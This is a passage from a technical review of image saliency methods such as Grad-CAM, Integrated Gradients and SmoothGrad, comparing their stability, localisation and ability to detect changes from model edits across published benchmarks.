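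Edits start from an already trained network, so they should cause less chance variation than training from scratch, but a shared starting point doesn't remove that variation. When Woerl and colleagues gave all copies of ResNet18 the same initial weights, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, because the order of the training images still differed. Averaging the maps works better because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so 30 copies improve the ratio about 5.5-fold. An engineer could likewise repeat an edit 30 times and average the maps, but this would show the edit's usual effect, which may differ from its effect on the one network in use.

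### What weight randomisation can and cannot prove

In the weight-randomisation test described earlier, Adebayo and colleagues found that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU, fails. In their ImageNet measurements, however, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed among the highest, close to that of Guided Backpropagation. A high SSIM between broad, smooth maps therefore doesn't rule out a large change to the model.

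They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits still showed the digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when a network's weights are randomised. They prove that, among maps whose expected covariance isn't negative, SSIM is lowest when the two maps are uncorrelated, so a generator of random noise gets the best possible score. They conclude that the test can't separate the effect of the randomised weights from the noise in the method. Randomisation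 may make this problem worse. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network less smooth, which would add noise to its gradients. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad's maps end up resembling the output of a noisy edge detector, so they don't become pure noise.

The ranking also conflicts with other evidence. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 regions that each method ranked highest with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation, which does poorly under randomisation, clearly outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. This test is imperfect too, because partly blurred photographs are unusual inputs for a network, but it uses the trained network that people want to explain.

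Their other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, and a good map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong internal signals also tend to stay influential. Suppose every signal in one group is at least five times as strong as every signal in another group of the same size. According to one of their theorems, if random weights make the strong group's contribution to the next unit positive, the weak group's contribution has at most about a 6% chance of exceeding it.

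The effect is largest in networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, and the maps barely changed. The maps were correct to this extent, but their sensitivity score would have been poor. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a method responds to the weights at all. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had already called for subtler, less disruptive tests.

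### Networks that differ in a known way

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built such a test by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, which is chance level, but didn't reduce the scene network's accuracy. When both networks receive the same picture, a good map should mark the object much more strongly for the object network than for the scene network.

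Their model contrast score measures this difference. Let $G(f)$ be the average map value inside the object's outline, over all images that network $f$ classifies correctly, with each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

If the object's average value is 0.60 for the object network and 0.25 for the scene network, the score is the difference, 0.35. Yang and Kim repeated the calculation with randomly chosen pixels to get a rough noise floor, which is how much the maps differ regardless of the object. Grad-CAM scored highest of the saliency maps, followed by SmoothGrad, which improved on the plain gradient.

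The score favours broad maps, though. A pixel-level map that marks 5% of the object's pixels at full strength for the object network and none for the scene network shows the change perfectly but scores only 0.05. A Grad-CAM blob that fills the object can score ten times as much. Yang and Kim cut off the most extreme values before rescaling some of the maps, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

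A second experiment is less vulnerable to the problem and closer to a model edit. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks that differed only in how many scene classes had a dog in every training image. A dog is strong evidence of a bamboo forest if only bamboo forests contain dogs, but it doesn't help identify the scene if every class contains them. Yang and Kim removed the dogs from the test photographs of bamboo forests, measured how much each network's accuracy fell, and correlated the drop with each method's score. This correlation doesn't depend on how bright a method's maps are overall, and Grad-CAM again did best of the saliency methods.

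However, the ten networks fall into two groups. Accuracy dropped by 14 to 21 points in the six networks with dogs in up to six scene classes, and by no more than 2 points in the other four. The correlation is therefore mainly evidence that Grad-CAM can be used to distinguish networks that use the dog from those that don't, and weaker evidence that it can detect finer differences in reliance. The objects also took up between a third and a half of the scene, enough to span several Grad-CAM cells, so the experiment tested detection in a large, known region and required only modest localisation precision.

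Smaller targets produce a different ranking. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. They added the trigger to some training images, changed their labels to the chosen answer and retrained the network. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases, and because they had placed the trigger themselves, they knew which part of the image a map should highlight.

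Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among a map's highest-ranked pixels. If a trigger has 100 pixels and 60 of them are in the top 1% of the map, recall at 1% is 0.6, compared with 0.01 for a random map. In a second test, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels with those of the clean photograph and checked whether the attack still worked. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, methods that score single pixels generally outperformed Grad-CAM on both tests. SmoothGrad was among the best at finding the trigger. Grad-CAM was competitive on invisible triggers that differed from image to image.

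The two benchmarks fit the view that Grad-CAM is better at detecting a change and pixel-level methods are better at locating it. But the benchmarks also differ in other ways, including the size of the target, and neither includes BlurIG. The backdoor benchmark computes all its maps from the edited network. A trigger with sharp edges might stand out in these maps even if the network had never learned to use it. To rule this out, one would give the same stamped image to the unedited network and subtract one map from the other.

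### Edits that change the answer but not the region

An edit can also change which class a network assigns to an object without changing the map. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether maps depend on the class they are supposed to explain. For ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly, they computed one map for the most probable class and another for the second most probable. They measured how much the highest-ranked 5% of pixels overlapped between the two maps, and tested whether the typical overlap was below one half.

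For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt, they found no evidence that the overlap was below a half, with $p$-values of 1, 1 and 0.87. On DenseNet-201 it was clearly below a half, but not when they used a different layer. High overlap isn't always a fault, because two similar classes may depend on the same region, as with the two species of gull earlier. But if an edit makes a network confuse such classes, someone who looks only at the map of the winning class may see no change.

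Their remedy, also called CASE, removes the part of the gradient that the class shares with its rivals. With $\gamma$ for the gradient of the class score in the chosen layer, and $\bar\gamma$ for the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it, the method uses

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle\gamma, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

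For example, suppose $\gamma$ is (3, 1), where the first feature responds to fur and the second to a pointed muzzle, and $\bar\gamma$ is (2, 0). The formula gives (0, 1), so the map marks only the muzzle. The overlap was significantly below a half on all four networks. When Williamson and colleagues covered the marked pixels, the network's confidence fell about as much as it did with Grad-CAM. An edit can change which classes a network confuses, so a comparison of two versions with this method should use the same three rival classes for both.

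### Recent comparisons after fine-tuning and compression

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) compares saliency maps before and after pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights. In its examples, Integrated Gradients maps become sharper with up to 30% pruning and noisier at 50% to 70%, while plain gradient maps are noisy even before pruning. The noise floor can therefore change with the model. A floor measured only on the original network would be too low for the heavily pruned one, and an engineer could mistake the extra noise for a shift in what the network relies on.

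*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compares two trained versions of each of three convolutional networks, using only images that all six models classify correctly. This prevents a changed prediction from causing the difference between the maps. It also excludes images that only one version classifies correctly, where an edit may have had the most effect. It would be better to analyse those images separately.

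The paper also rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps only the areas above 0.2. Such a cut-off worsens the rescaling problem described for Grad-CAM, because an edit that strengthens the highest-scoring area can push an unchanged area below 0.2 and remove it from the map.

*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compares networks tuned to classify images with networks tuned on captions. It uses attention rollout, which traces how a transformer passes information between image patches, and a gradient-weighted version of rollout. The differences are subtle, but the caption-tuned networks mark less of the background, whether or not the prediction is correct. The gradient-weighted maps show this more clearly but also have more speckle, especially in the background. Repeating each kind of tuning with new random seeds would show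 whether the difference between the networks is larger than the variation between seeds.

### How to compare two versions of a network

Compute both maps for the same class, even if the edit changed the prediction, and use the class score instead of the probability. Woerl and colleagues show that the gradient of a probability vanishes as the probability approaches 0 or 1. With two classes it is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$$

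If an edit raises $p$ from 0.9 to 0.999, the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks about 90-fold. The map then fades almost completely, even if the gradients of both scores stay the same.

A change caused by the edit is easier to tell apart from noise if both maps are made with the same settings, including the same random noise. Suppose the gradients at a pixel vary with a standard deviation of 1, and each SmoothGrad map averages 50 noisy copies of the image. If each map uses its own noise, the difference between the two maps has a standard error of 0.20. If both versions of the network receive the same 50 copies, and their gradients have a correlation of 0.9 across these copies, the error falls to 0.06. With shared noise, the error is exactly zero for an unchanged network, and the advantage shrinks as the two versions become less alike. Repeating the comparison with a second shared set of noise will show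 whether the result depends on the particular samples.

The maps from before and after the edit should be on the same scale, for instance by dividing both by the largest value in the map from before the edit. Rescaling each map separately hides an edit that halves every score, as we saw with Grad-CAM. The raw maps should keep their plus and minus signs, with absolute values used only for display or if the chosen measure needs them.

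The next step is to measure the noise floor with control edits, which use the same number of training steps and learning rate as the real edit but leave out the feature it is meant to introduce. If the real edit fine-tunes a network on images with a sticker, a control could fine-tune it on the same images without the sticker. Each control is compared with the original network in the same way as the real edit, and the change in the maps is averaged over the same photographs. If the real edit had no effect beyond that of a control, it would be equally likely to take any place when the edits are ranked by average change. With 19 controls, the chance that it would come first is 1 in 20. More photographs make each average more precise, but they don't replace the controls, because a thousand maps from one edited network come from a single edit.

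Researchers can repeat the comparison on slightly altered copies of the photographs and, after undoing any flip or shift, check whether the difference between the two maps stays the same. A difference that appears for the original photograph but not for a copy that is 2% brighter is weak evidence of how the edited network treats such pictures in general.

The last step is to test where the map changed. Finer maps produce more false positives because they have more positions to test. A test that wrongly flags 5% of unchanged positions would flag about two of Grad-CAM's 49 cells, but about 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a pixel-level map. One solution is to find the largest change anywhere in the map for each control edit, then flag a position only if its change exceeds nearly all of these maxima. If the edit has a known target, such as a sticker, it is simpler to choose that region in advance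 and compare the change there with the change in the controls.

A map can only suggest a region, so the last step is to intervene on the image. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the class score after the edit minus the score before it, and let $x_R$ be the image with region $R$ replaced. The influence that the region gained through the edit is

$$\Delta(x) - \Delta(x_R)$$

Suppose both versions give a photograph of a bird a score of 10. When we cover the beak, the old version's score drops to 7 and the new version's stays at 10. Then $\Delta(x)$ is 0 and $\Delta(x_R)$ is 3, so the beak has lost 3 points of influence even though the score for the full image hasn't changed. If the eye has gained 3 points, the edit moved the network's reliance from the beak to the eye. For a planted sticker, the best replacement is the same photograph without the sticker. In other cases, a blurred patch is less disruptive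 than a grey one. Replacing other regions of the same size will show whether the effect is specific to the region the map marked.

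## Does the trade-off come from the method, the layer it reads or the way it is measured?

Grad-CAM differs from the pixel-level methods in its formula, the late layer it reads and the coarseness of its maps. Its maps may also score well on the usual similarity measures simply because they are smooth, regardless of what they highlight. Any of these differences could explain why Grad-CAM has the lower noise floor. If the cause is the formula, a better pixel-level formula could remove the trade-off, but if it is the similarity measure, part of the trade-off is an artefact of how stability is measured.

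### A larger test of stability

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar released their benchmark, the Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS), in April 2026. It has about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They computed maps for four networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16) and altered each image in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 1.5-fold increase in brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. They scored only the pairs where the network predicted the same class for the original and altered images.

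The four methods are Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at noisy points between a baseline and the image. SmoothGrad and BlurIG are missing, so Integrated Gradients has to stand in for them here. These are the average scores on ImageNet:

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
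| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation was about 0.93 for Grad-CAM and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM also had the highest average in all 12 combinations of data set and network. LIME came last, as it did in the earlier test with noisy digits, even though it scores whole patches.

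Few pairs remained after some of the alterations. On average, the predicted class stayed the same for 35% of images after added noise and 31% after rotation, but for only 1.0% after compression, 0.8% after brightening and 0.1% after the shift. These figures don't fit the paper's other numbers. The paper gives an average of 63% for ImageNet, but averaging the highest rates it reports for each alteration gives only 41%. It also gives 0.790 as the lowest Grad-CAM score for any network on ImageNet, which is above the overall average of 0.722. Grad-CAM's lead is probably too large for such errors to reverse it, but the exact values need checking against the published code.

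The COCO results are hard to interpret for another reason. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's last layer with a new one for COCO's 80 categories but did not fine-tune the networks on COCO. If the new layer was untrained, the predicted classes were close to arbitrary.

FASS also seems to penalise maps for rotating with the image. Daroya and colleagues undid each flip or rotation before comparing maps, but the FASS paper describes no such step. A 15-degree rotation moves a point 50 pixels from the centre by 13 pixels. Even if the map rotates perfectly with the image, a thin line in a pixel-level map then no longer overlaps its old position, while a broad Grad-CAM highlight still does. This may be why FASS scores are lower on average for geometric changes than for photometric ones (0.497 and 0.557), the opposite of what Daroya and colleagues found for most methods.

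FASS measures stability alone. It doesn't test whether a map marks what the network used, or whether the map changes with the model.

### What the similarity measures reward

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid works like a low-pass filter, removing fine detail and absorbing small local changes. The grid also affects how the measures score the maps, because if the 49 values behind an enlarged Grad-CAM map keep their order, most of the pixels between them do too.

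Two pixel-level maps can share a regional pattern and still correlate weakly when compared pixel by pixel. Suppose the shared pattern is constant within each 32 by 32 pixel cell, and each pixel in each map also has independent noise with four times the variance of the pattern. The correlation between the maps is then $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, close to the result for Integrated Gradients. Averaging the 1,024 pixels in each cell divides the noise variance by 1,024 and raises the correlation to 0.996.

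Rank correlation may also favour Grad-CAM because of how FASS handles equal scores. FASS ranks scores by sorting them twice, which gives equal scores different ranks. If the sort keeps equal scores in their original order, areas that are blank in both maps get matching ranks, which raises the correlation. Grad-CAM maps have many equal scores if the Grad-CAM implementation sets negative values to zero.

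SSIM favours maps with little local contrast, because of the constant $c_2$ in its formula. If two small patches each have a standard deviation of 0.01 and are completely unrelated, the pattern part of SSIM is

$$\frac{0.03^2}{0.01^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.82$$

In a Grad-CAM map, such a patch could be a gentle slope that rises by 0.1 from one cell to the next. Two of these slopes at right angles to each other would have an SSIM of 0.82. In an Integrated Gradients map, the patch could be faint speckle, because rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 squeezes most pixels into a narrow range if a few have extreme scores. SSIM can therefore overstate the similarity of faint maps as much as that of smooth ones. The SSIM of 0.706 for Integrated Gradients may be too high, given a rank correlation of only 0.21.

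The top-100 overlap has the opposite problem for Grad-CAM, because a small shift in the peak can replace most of the top pixels, as with the top 500 in Ye and Farnia's comparison. FASS gives every pixel three entries, one for each colour, but Grad-CAM has only one value per pixel, so its top 100 entries probably cover about 33 pixels, or 3% of a cell. Even 100 separate pixels would fill less than a tenth of a cell.

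An overlap of 0.314 means about 48 of 100 entries are shared, and 0.060 means about 11. Two random sets of 100 would share 0.07 entries on average, so Integrated Gradients keeps far more of its top pixels than expected by chance.

There is no obvious reason to choose 100 rather than 1,000 entries. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) instead estimates how far down the ranking the order is reliable. This approach suits methods with a random component, such as SmoothGrad. It could show a user whether the order is reliable for the top 20 pixels or only for the top three.

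Distance-based measures can also mislead. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest change in a map relative to the change in the image, and max-sensitivity is the largest change by itself. Dividing every score in a method's maps by ten makes both values ten times smaller, unless the program rescales the maps first. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports both measures and a third that uses relative changes. On all three and with six networks, the middle half of the results for its variant of Integrated Gradients doesn't overlap with that of any competing method. If this holds up, the method's formula matters too, at least under the small image changes that such measures use.

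### A control that would separate grain from layer

A simple control would be to average each pixel-level map down to 7 by 7 cells, enlarge it in the same way as a Grad-CAM map, and then compare the maps for the original and altered images. This would show whether the instability is only in the fine detail or also affects whole regions. FASS doesn't include this control.

If the coarsened Integrated Gradients maps were about as stable as Grad-CAM's, the difference in resolution would explain most of the gap in stability. A pixel-level map would then contain a stable regional map plus unstable detail. If the coarsened maps were still much less stable, going back through the whole network to the input would be adding errors that span entire regions, and Grad-CAM's stability would depend partly on its reading a late layer.

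An intermediate result is also possible, because the noise in neighbouring pixels is unlikely to be independent. In the example above, if each block of 8 by 8 pixels shared the same noise, a cell would contain only 16 independent noise values. Averaging would then raise the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of 0.996.

The pixel scores in each cell have to be averaged with their signs. Suppose every pixel has a true score of 0.1 in one cell and 0 in another, with noise of standard deviation 1 in both. The signed averages differ by 0.1, and each has an error of 0.03, so the difference is detectable. Averages of absolute values would be 0.802 and 0.798, with errors of 0.02, so the difference would be too small to detect.

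A second check, which would make the comparison fairer, is to measure how similar each method's maps are for unrelated photographs. Objects are often near the centre of a picture, so Grad-CAM maps of two different photographs may look alike. If unrelated maps had an SSIM of 0.7 for Grad-CAM and 0.6 for Integrated Gradients, the FASS scores would lie 62% and 27% of the way from those values to 1, the SSIM of identical maps. Grad-CAM would still score higher.

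Someone checking a model edit would need the coarsened map to respond to the edit as well as be stable. Testing for that response would require two versions of the network.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao and colleagues compared saliency methods at the same layer, using a test in which the correct region is approximately known. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, arranged four from different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, and computed a map for one of those classes. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls inside that class's photograph. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25.

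Rao, Böhle and Schiele first tested VGG11 and ResNet18, then extended the study to seven convolutional networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). At the input layer, Integrated Gradients localised poorly, with positive values almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Its localisation improved steadily at deeper layers and was comparable to Grad-CAM's at the last one. Grad-CAM localised poorly except near the last layer. At the input layer of VGG19, it marked edges in all four photographs, and its median score was below that of a uniform map.

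The gap therefore nearly vanishes when both methods read the last layer, and the late layer seems to account for most of Grad-CAM's advantage in localisation. For networks like ResNet-50, this follows directly from the formulas. The steps after the last convolutional layer are linear, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each feature value by its constant gradient and adds up the results:

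$$\sum_k A_{ij}^k \times \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

This is Grad-CAM's weighted sum before it removes negative values. The two methods produce the same map, so they must be equally stable. For ResNet-50, the formula alone therefore can't explain the stability gap in FASS. The gap must come mostly from the layer, either because late features are steadier or because there are only 49 positions. VGG19 is more informative about localisation because non-linear layers follow its last convolutional layer, so the two methods can differ.

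The grid test can penalise a correct map, because the network processes all four photographs together and one of them can affect the score for another. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, parts of the second dog may count as evidence for the first breed, so a map that marks both dogs may be correct.

Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity in a stricter version. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and connected each class score to only one of them. They also placed two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, only one of which could affect the score. Grad-CAM marked both at the last layer because it averages the gradient over all positions. Integrated Gradients was almost perfect at every layer because the gradient is zero wherever there is no connection. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, as it doesn't check whether the map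 marks the right pixels within the photograph.

Maps read at the input layer don't always localise poorly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer. In the ordinary grid test, it localised well even at the input, but only with settings that gave enough extra weight to positive contributions. Rao and colleagues also show that the network in the stricter test can be rebuilt, without changing its outputs, so that LRP marks mostly photographs that cannot affect the score. A high grid score is therefore weak evidence that an LRP map reflects the whole network.

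### Blurring the map instead of the model

Rao and colleagues also applied a Gaussian blur to a finished Integrated Gradients map. Unlike SmoothGrad, this averages over neighbouring pixels. With the widest blur (a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on a grid 448 pixels wide), the input-layer map localised better on VGG19 than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. The blurred map also explains the whole network instead of only the last part.

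The improvement comes partly from positive and negative noise cancelling, which reveals evidence that was already in the original map. Suppose the pixels in the correct photograph contribute +60 and −50, and those in each of the other three contribute +50 and −50. Only positive values count, so the score is $60/(60+150) = 0.29$. A blur wide enough to mix the values within each photograph, but not between photographs, leaves +10 in the correct one and zero in the others, which gives a score of 1.

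Blurring also made Integrated Gradients succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The table shows the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores, with Integrated Gradients at the input layer and Grad-CAM at the last:

| Blur (standard deviation) | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| About 8 pixels | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| About 32 pixels | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| About 64 pixels | 0.72 | 0.44 |

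These correlations show that the methods tend to do well or badly on the same images, which is weaker than showing that their maps match. They still support the view that a noisy pixel-level map contains some of the regional information in a Grad-CAM map. They are the closest evidence here to the 7 by 7 control, but Rao and colleagues tested localisation, not stability.

Gaussian blurring localised better than SmoothGrad in most of Rao and colleagues' comparisons. On VGG11, it did better with both Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, but on ResNet18 it did better only with Integrated Gradients. They attribute the exception to batch normalisation, which re-centres the signals inside a network and may scramble the signs of the contributions. They used the best noise level for SmoothGrad between 1% and 30% but only 15 noisy copies per image, so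 50 copies might have narrowed the gap. Even so, blurring a finished map requires no further passes through the network.

Blurring removes fine detail. When the blur had a standard deviation of 32 pixels, the width of a ResNet-50 cell, the maps looked somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's. Blurred maps may show more reliably than raw ones that an edit moved the evidence from one object to another, but they can't separate a beak from an eye 20 pixels away. Blurring also spreads some of the map into neighbouring photographs, which slightly lowered the scores in the stricter test.

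### Medical images under noise and attack

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar cite two earlier studies of medical images. Arun and colleagues (2021) found that several gradient-based methods located disease no better than chance, and that their maps varied substantially when the model was retrained. A bias in SSIM or rank correlation can't explain the poor localisation, because the maps were compared with the diseased area, not with other maps. The cause could be the methods, or networks that relied on something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues (2022) reported that Grad-CAM located ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays significantly less well than radiologists did. It did worse on small or irregular abnormalities, as one would expect from a coarse grid.

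Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten methods on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, eight with four convolutional networks and the other two with four transformers. They lowered the images' contrast, compressed them or added speckle. They also searched for changes of at most 2 steps out of 255 per pixel value that would reduce the scores of a map's most important pixels without changing the prediction.

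Their agreement score first averages each map over 3 by 3 pixels and then compares how the total importance is distributed over the image. They also used SSIM and the straight-line distance between maps. The averages below, calculated from their results for the four convolutional networks on skin photographs, show how much the ranking depends on the measure:

| Alteration | Method | Agreement | SSIM | Distance (lower is more stable) |
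|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Grad-CAM | 0.73 | 0.66 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary | Grad-CAM++ | 0.82 | 0.73 | 36.6 |
| Ordinary | SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Targeted | Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.44 | 66.3 |
| Targeted | Grad-CAM++ | 0.65 | 0.42 | 69.2 |
| Targeted | SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.73 | 6.9 |

Repetto and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks. It leads on all three measures (agreement, SSIM and distance) under targeted changes, but only on distance under ordinary changes, where Grad-CAM++ leads on the other two.

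The distance measure makes faint maps look more stable. If the maps run from 0 to 1, two SmoothGrad maps that differ by 0.03 at every pixel are 6.7 apart, while two Grad-CAM maps that differ by 0.3 at half the pixels are 47.5 apart. The pixel differences are invented, but the resulting distances are close to the reported ones. SmoothGrad's small distance may mostly reflect how little of the image it marks brightly.

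The ordinary alterations also changed many predictions. Compression and speckle lowered accuracy from above 0.9 to between 0.72 and 0.83. Repetto and colleagues applied them to all test images and did not mention excluding those whose predicted class changed. Lower contrast hardly affected accuracy, so it gives the clearest comparison of the two methods. Under lower contrast, average SSIM was 0.83 for Grad-CAM and 0.70 for SmoothGrad. But on ConvNeXt, SmoothGrad scored higher, at 0.82 against 0.60 for Grad-CAM.

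The targeted changes may be easier to find for Grad-CAM because its map depends directly on feature values, which change smoothly except where a ReLU switches on or off. The gradient that SmoothGrad averages changes only in jumps. If Repetto and colleagues used the original networks, without the smooth substitute for ReLU that Ghorbani and colleagues needed, their search had little information about which changes would alter the SmoothGrad map.

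This study mainly suggests that the measure and the type of alteration determine which method looks stable. It also suggests that the formula matters somewhat, because Grad-CAM++ normally uses the same layer as Grad-CAM but had higher agreement under both types of alteration. It provides little evidence about grain, since averaging over 9 pixels is very different from averaging over 1,024.

### Larger models and smaller targets

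The network might matter more than the method, the layer or the measurement if larger networks used clearer evidence. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters. The networks were tested on chest X-rays with signs of COVID-19, photographs of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays with a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). Each data set includes outlines of the relevant area.

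The main score is the share of a map's highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the outline, counting only as many pixels as the outline contains. For an outline of 1,000 pixels, that means the map's top 1,000. A random map would score about the same as the share of the image the outline covers. The table gives averages over all 11 networks, calculated from the paper's results. Feature Permutation swaps 16 by 16 pixel patches between images and records how the network's output changes.

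| Images | Random map | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Input gradient | Feature Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.015 |

Larger networks did not consistently score higher. Pre-training made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently improve how well they localised the annotated region either.

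A second score in the study combines the share of positive values inside the outline with the share of negative values outside it. Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so they can score at most 0.5, while signed maps can reach 1. An uninformative map with the same positive value everywhere would score half the outline's share of the image, or 0.15. Grad-CAM averages 0.18, only 0.03 higher. Cedro and Chlebus give 0 as the baseline for Grad-CAM and conclude that its scores for cats and dogs are clearly higher, but that comparison makes its advantage look much larger.

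The study didn't measure stability in these localisation tests, but its results help separate the effect of a map's coarseness from the effect of the layer the method reads. Feature Permutation works on the input image and scores coarse patches. It came first on the COVID-19 images and last on the cats and dogs, so coarse patches alone don't ensure good localisation. Grad-CAM usually has a 14 by 14 grid on the two transformers, finer than the 7 by 7 grid on the ResNets. Yet on cats and dogs it scored only 0.31 with each transformer, compared with 0.46 with a pre-trained ResNet-50.

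The pneumothorax results fit the idea that coarse cells make small targets hard to localise. The average outline contains 709 pixels, fewer than one ResNet-50 cell covers, and both pixel-level methods scored higher than Grad-CAM. However, all the scores are so low that the networks may have relied on evidence outside the outlines, in which case even a map that showed this evidence perfectly would score badly.

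## What does a method need to be both fine and stable, and which existing ones come close?

To be useful for checking a model edit, a saliency method should meet five conditions:

1. Its grain is no larger than the region where the edit should take effect. For a beak 12 pixels wide, that means cells of 12 pixels or less.
2. Its maps hardly change when the image changes but the prediction doesn't, after we undo any flip or shift.
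3. The maps from before and after the edit differ by more than the noise floor.
4. They differ in the right place. Covering that region should affect the two versions' scores differently, and covering other regions should not.
5. The map is faithful to the network as it stands, so removing what it marks changes that network's output.

Each of the methods below meets some of these conditions. Maps taken from a network's middle layers probably come closest to being both fine and stable, but the main study of such maps didn't test them on altered images.

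### Where the conditions conflict

A fine grain conflicts with stability because a small cell averages out less noise. Suppose an edit adds $\delta$ to every pixel score in a square $w$ pixels wide, and each score also has independent noise of standard deviation $\tau$. If we average the scores over cells $s$ pixels wide, the edit stands out from the noise by

$$\frac{s\,\delta}{\tau}\ \text{ when } s \le w, \qquad \frac{w^2}{s}\,\frac{\delta}{\tau}\ \text{ when } s \ge w$$

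For a beak 12 pixels wide and an effect half as large as the noise, the ratios are:

| Cell width in pixels | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect divided by noise | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

The edit is easiest to detect with cells as large as its effect. Single pixels and Grad-CAM's 32-pixel cells both do much worse. This calculation assumes that the cells line up with the beak. A fine map can be averaged to any larger cell size afterwards, but the detail missing from a coarse map can't be recovered.

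Stability also conflicts with faithfulness. If a function returns the larger of two pixel values, its gradient jumps when the other pixel becomes the larger one, so a map that stays steady there can't match the gradient. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that no map can be best at faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and simplicity at once unless the model is linear.

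A method can in principle be both stable when the image changes and sensitive to changes in the network. But the step that stabilises a map can also remove the effect of a change to the network, as SmoothGrad's noise can when that effect depends on a faint watermark.

### Finer class activation maps

HiResCAM replaces Grad-CAM's average gradient with each position's own:

$$L_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,A_{ij}^k$$

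In the earlier example, Grad-CAM's map stayed the same after an edit made the output layer use the right side of the image instead of the left. HiResCAM's map changes from (4, 0) to (0, 4) after the same edit.

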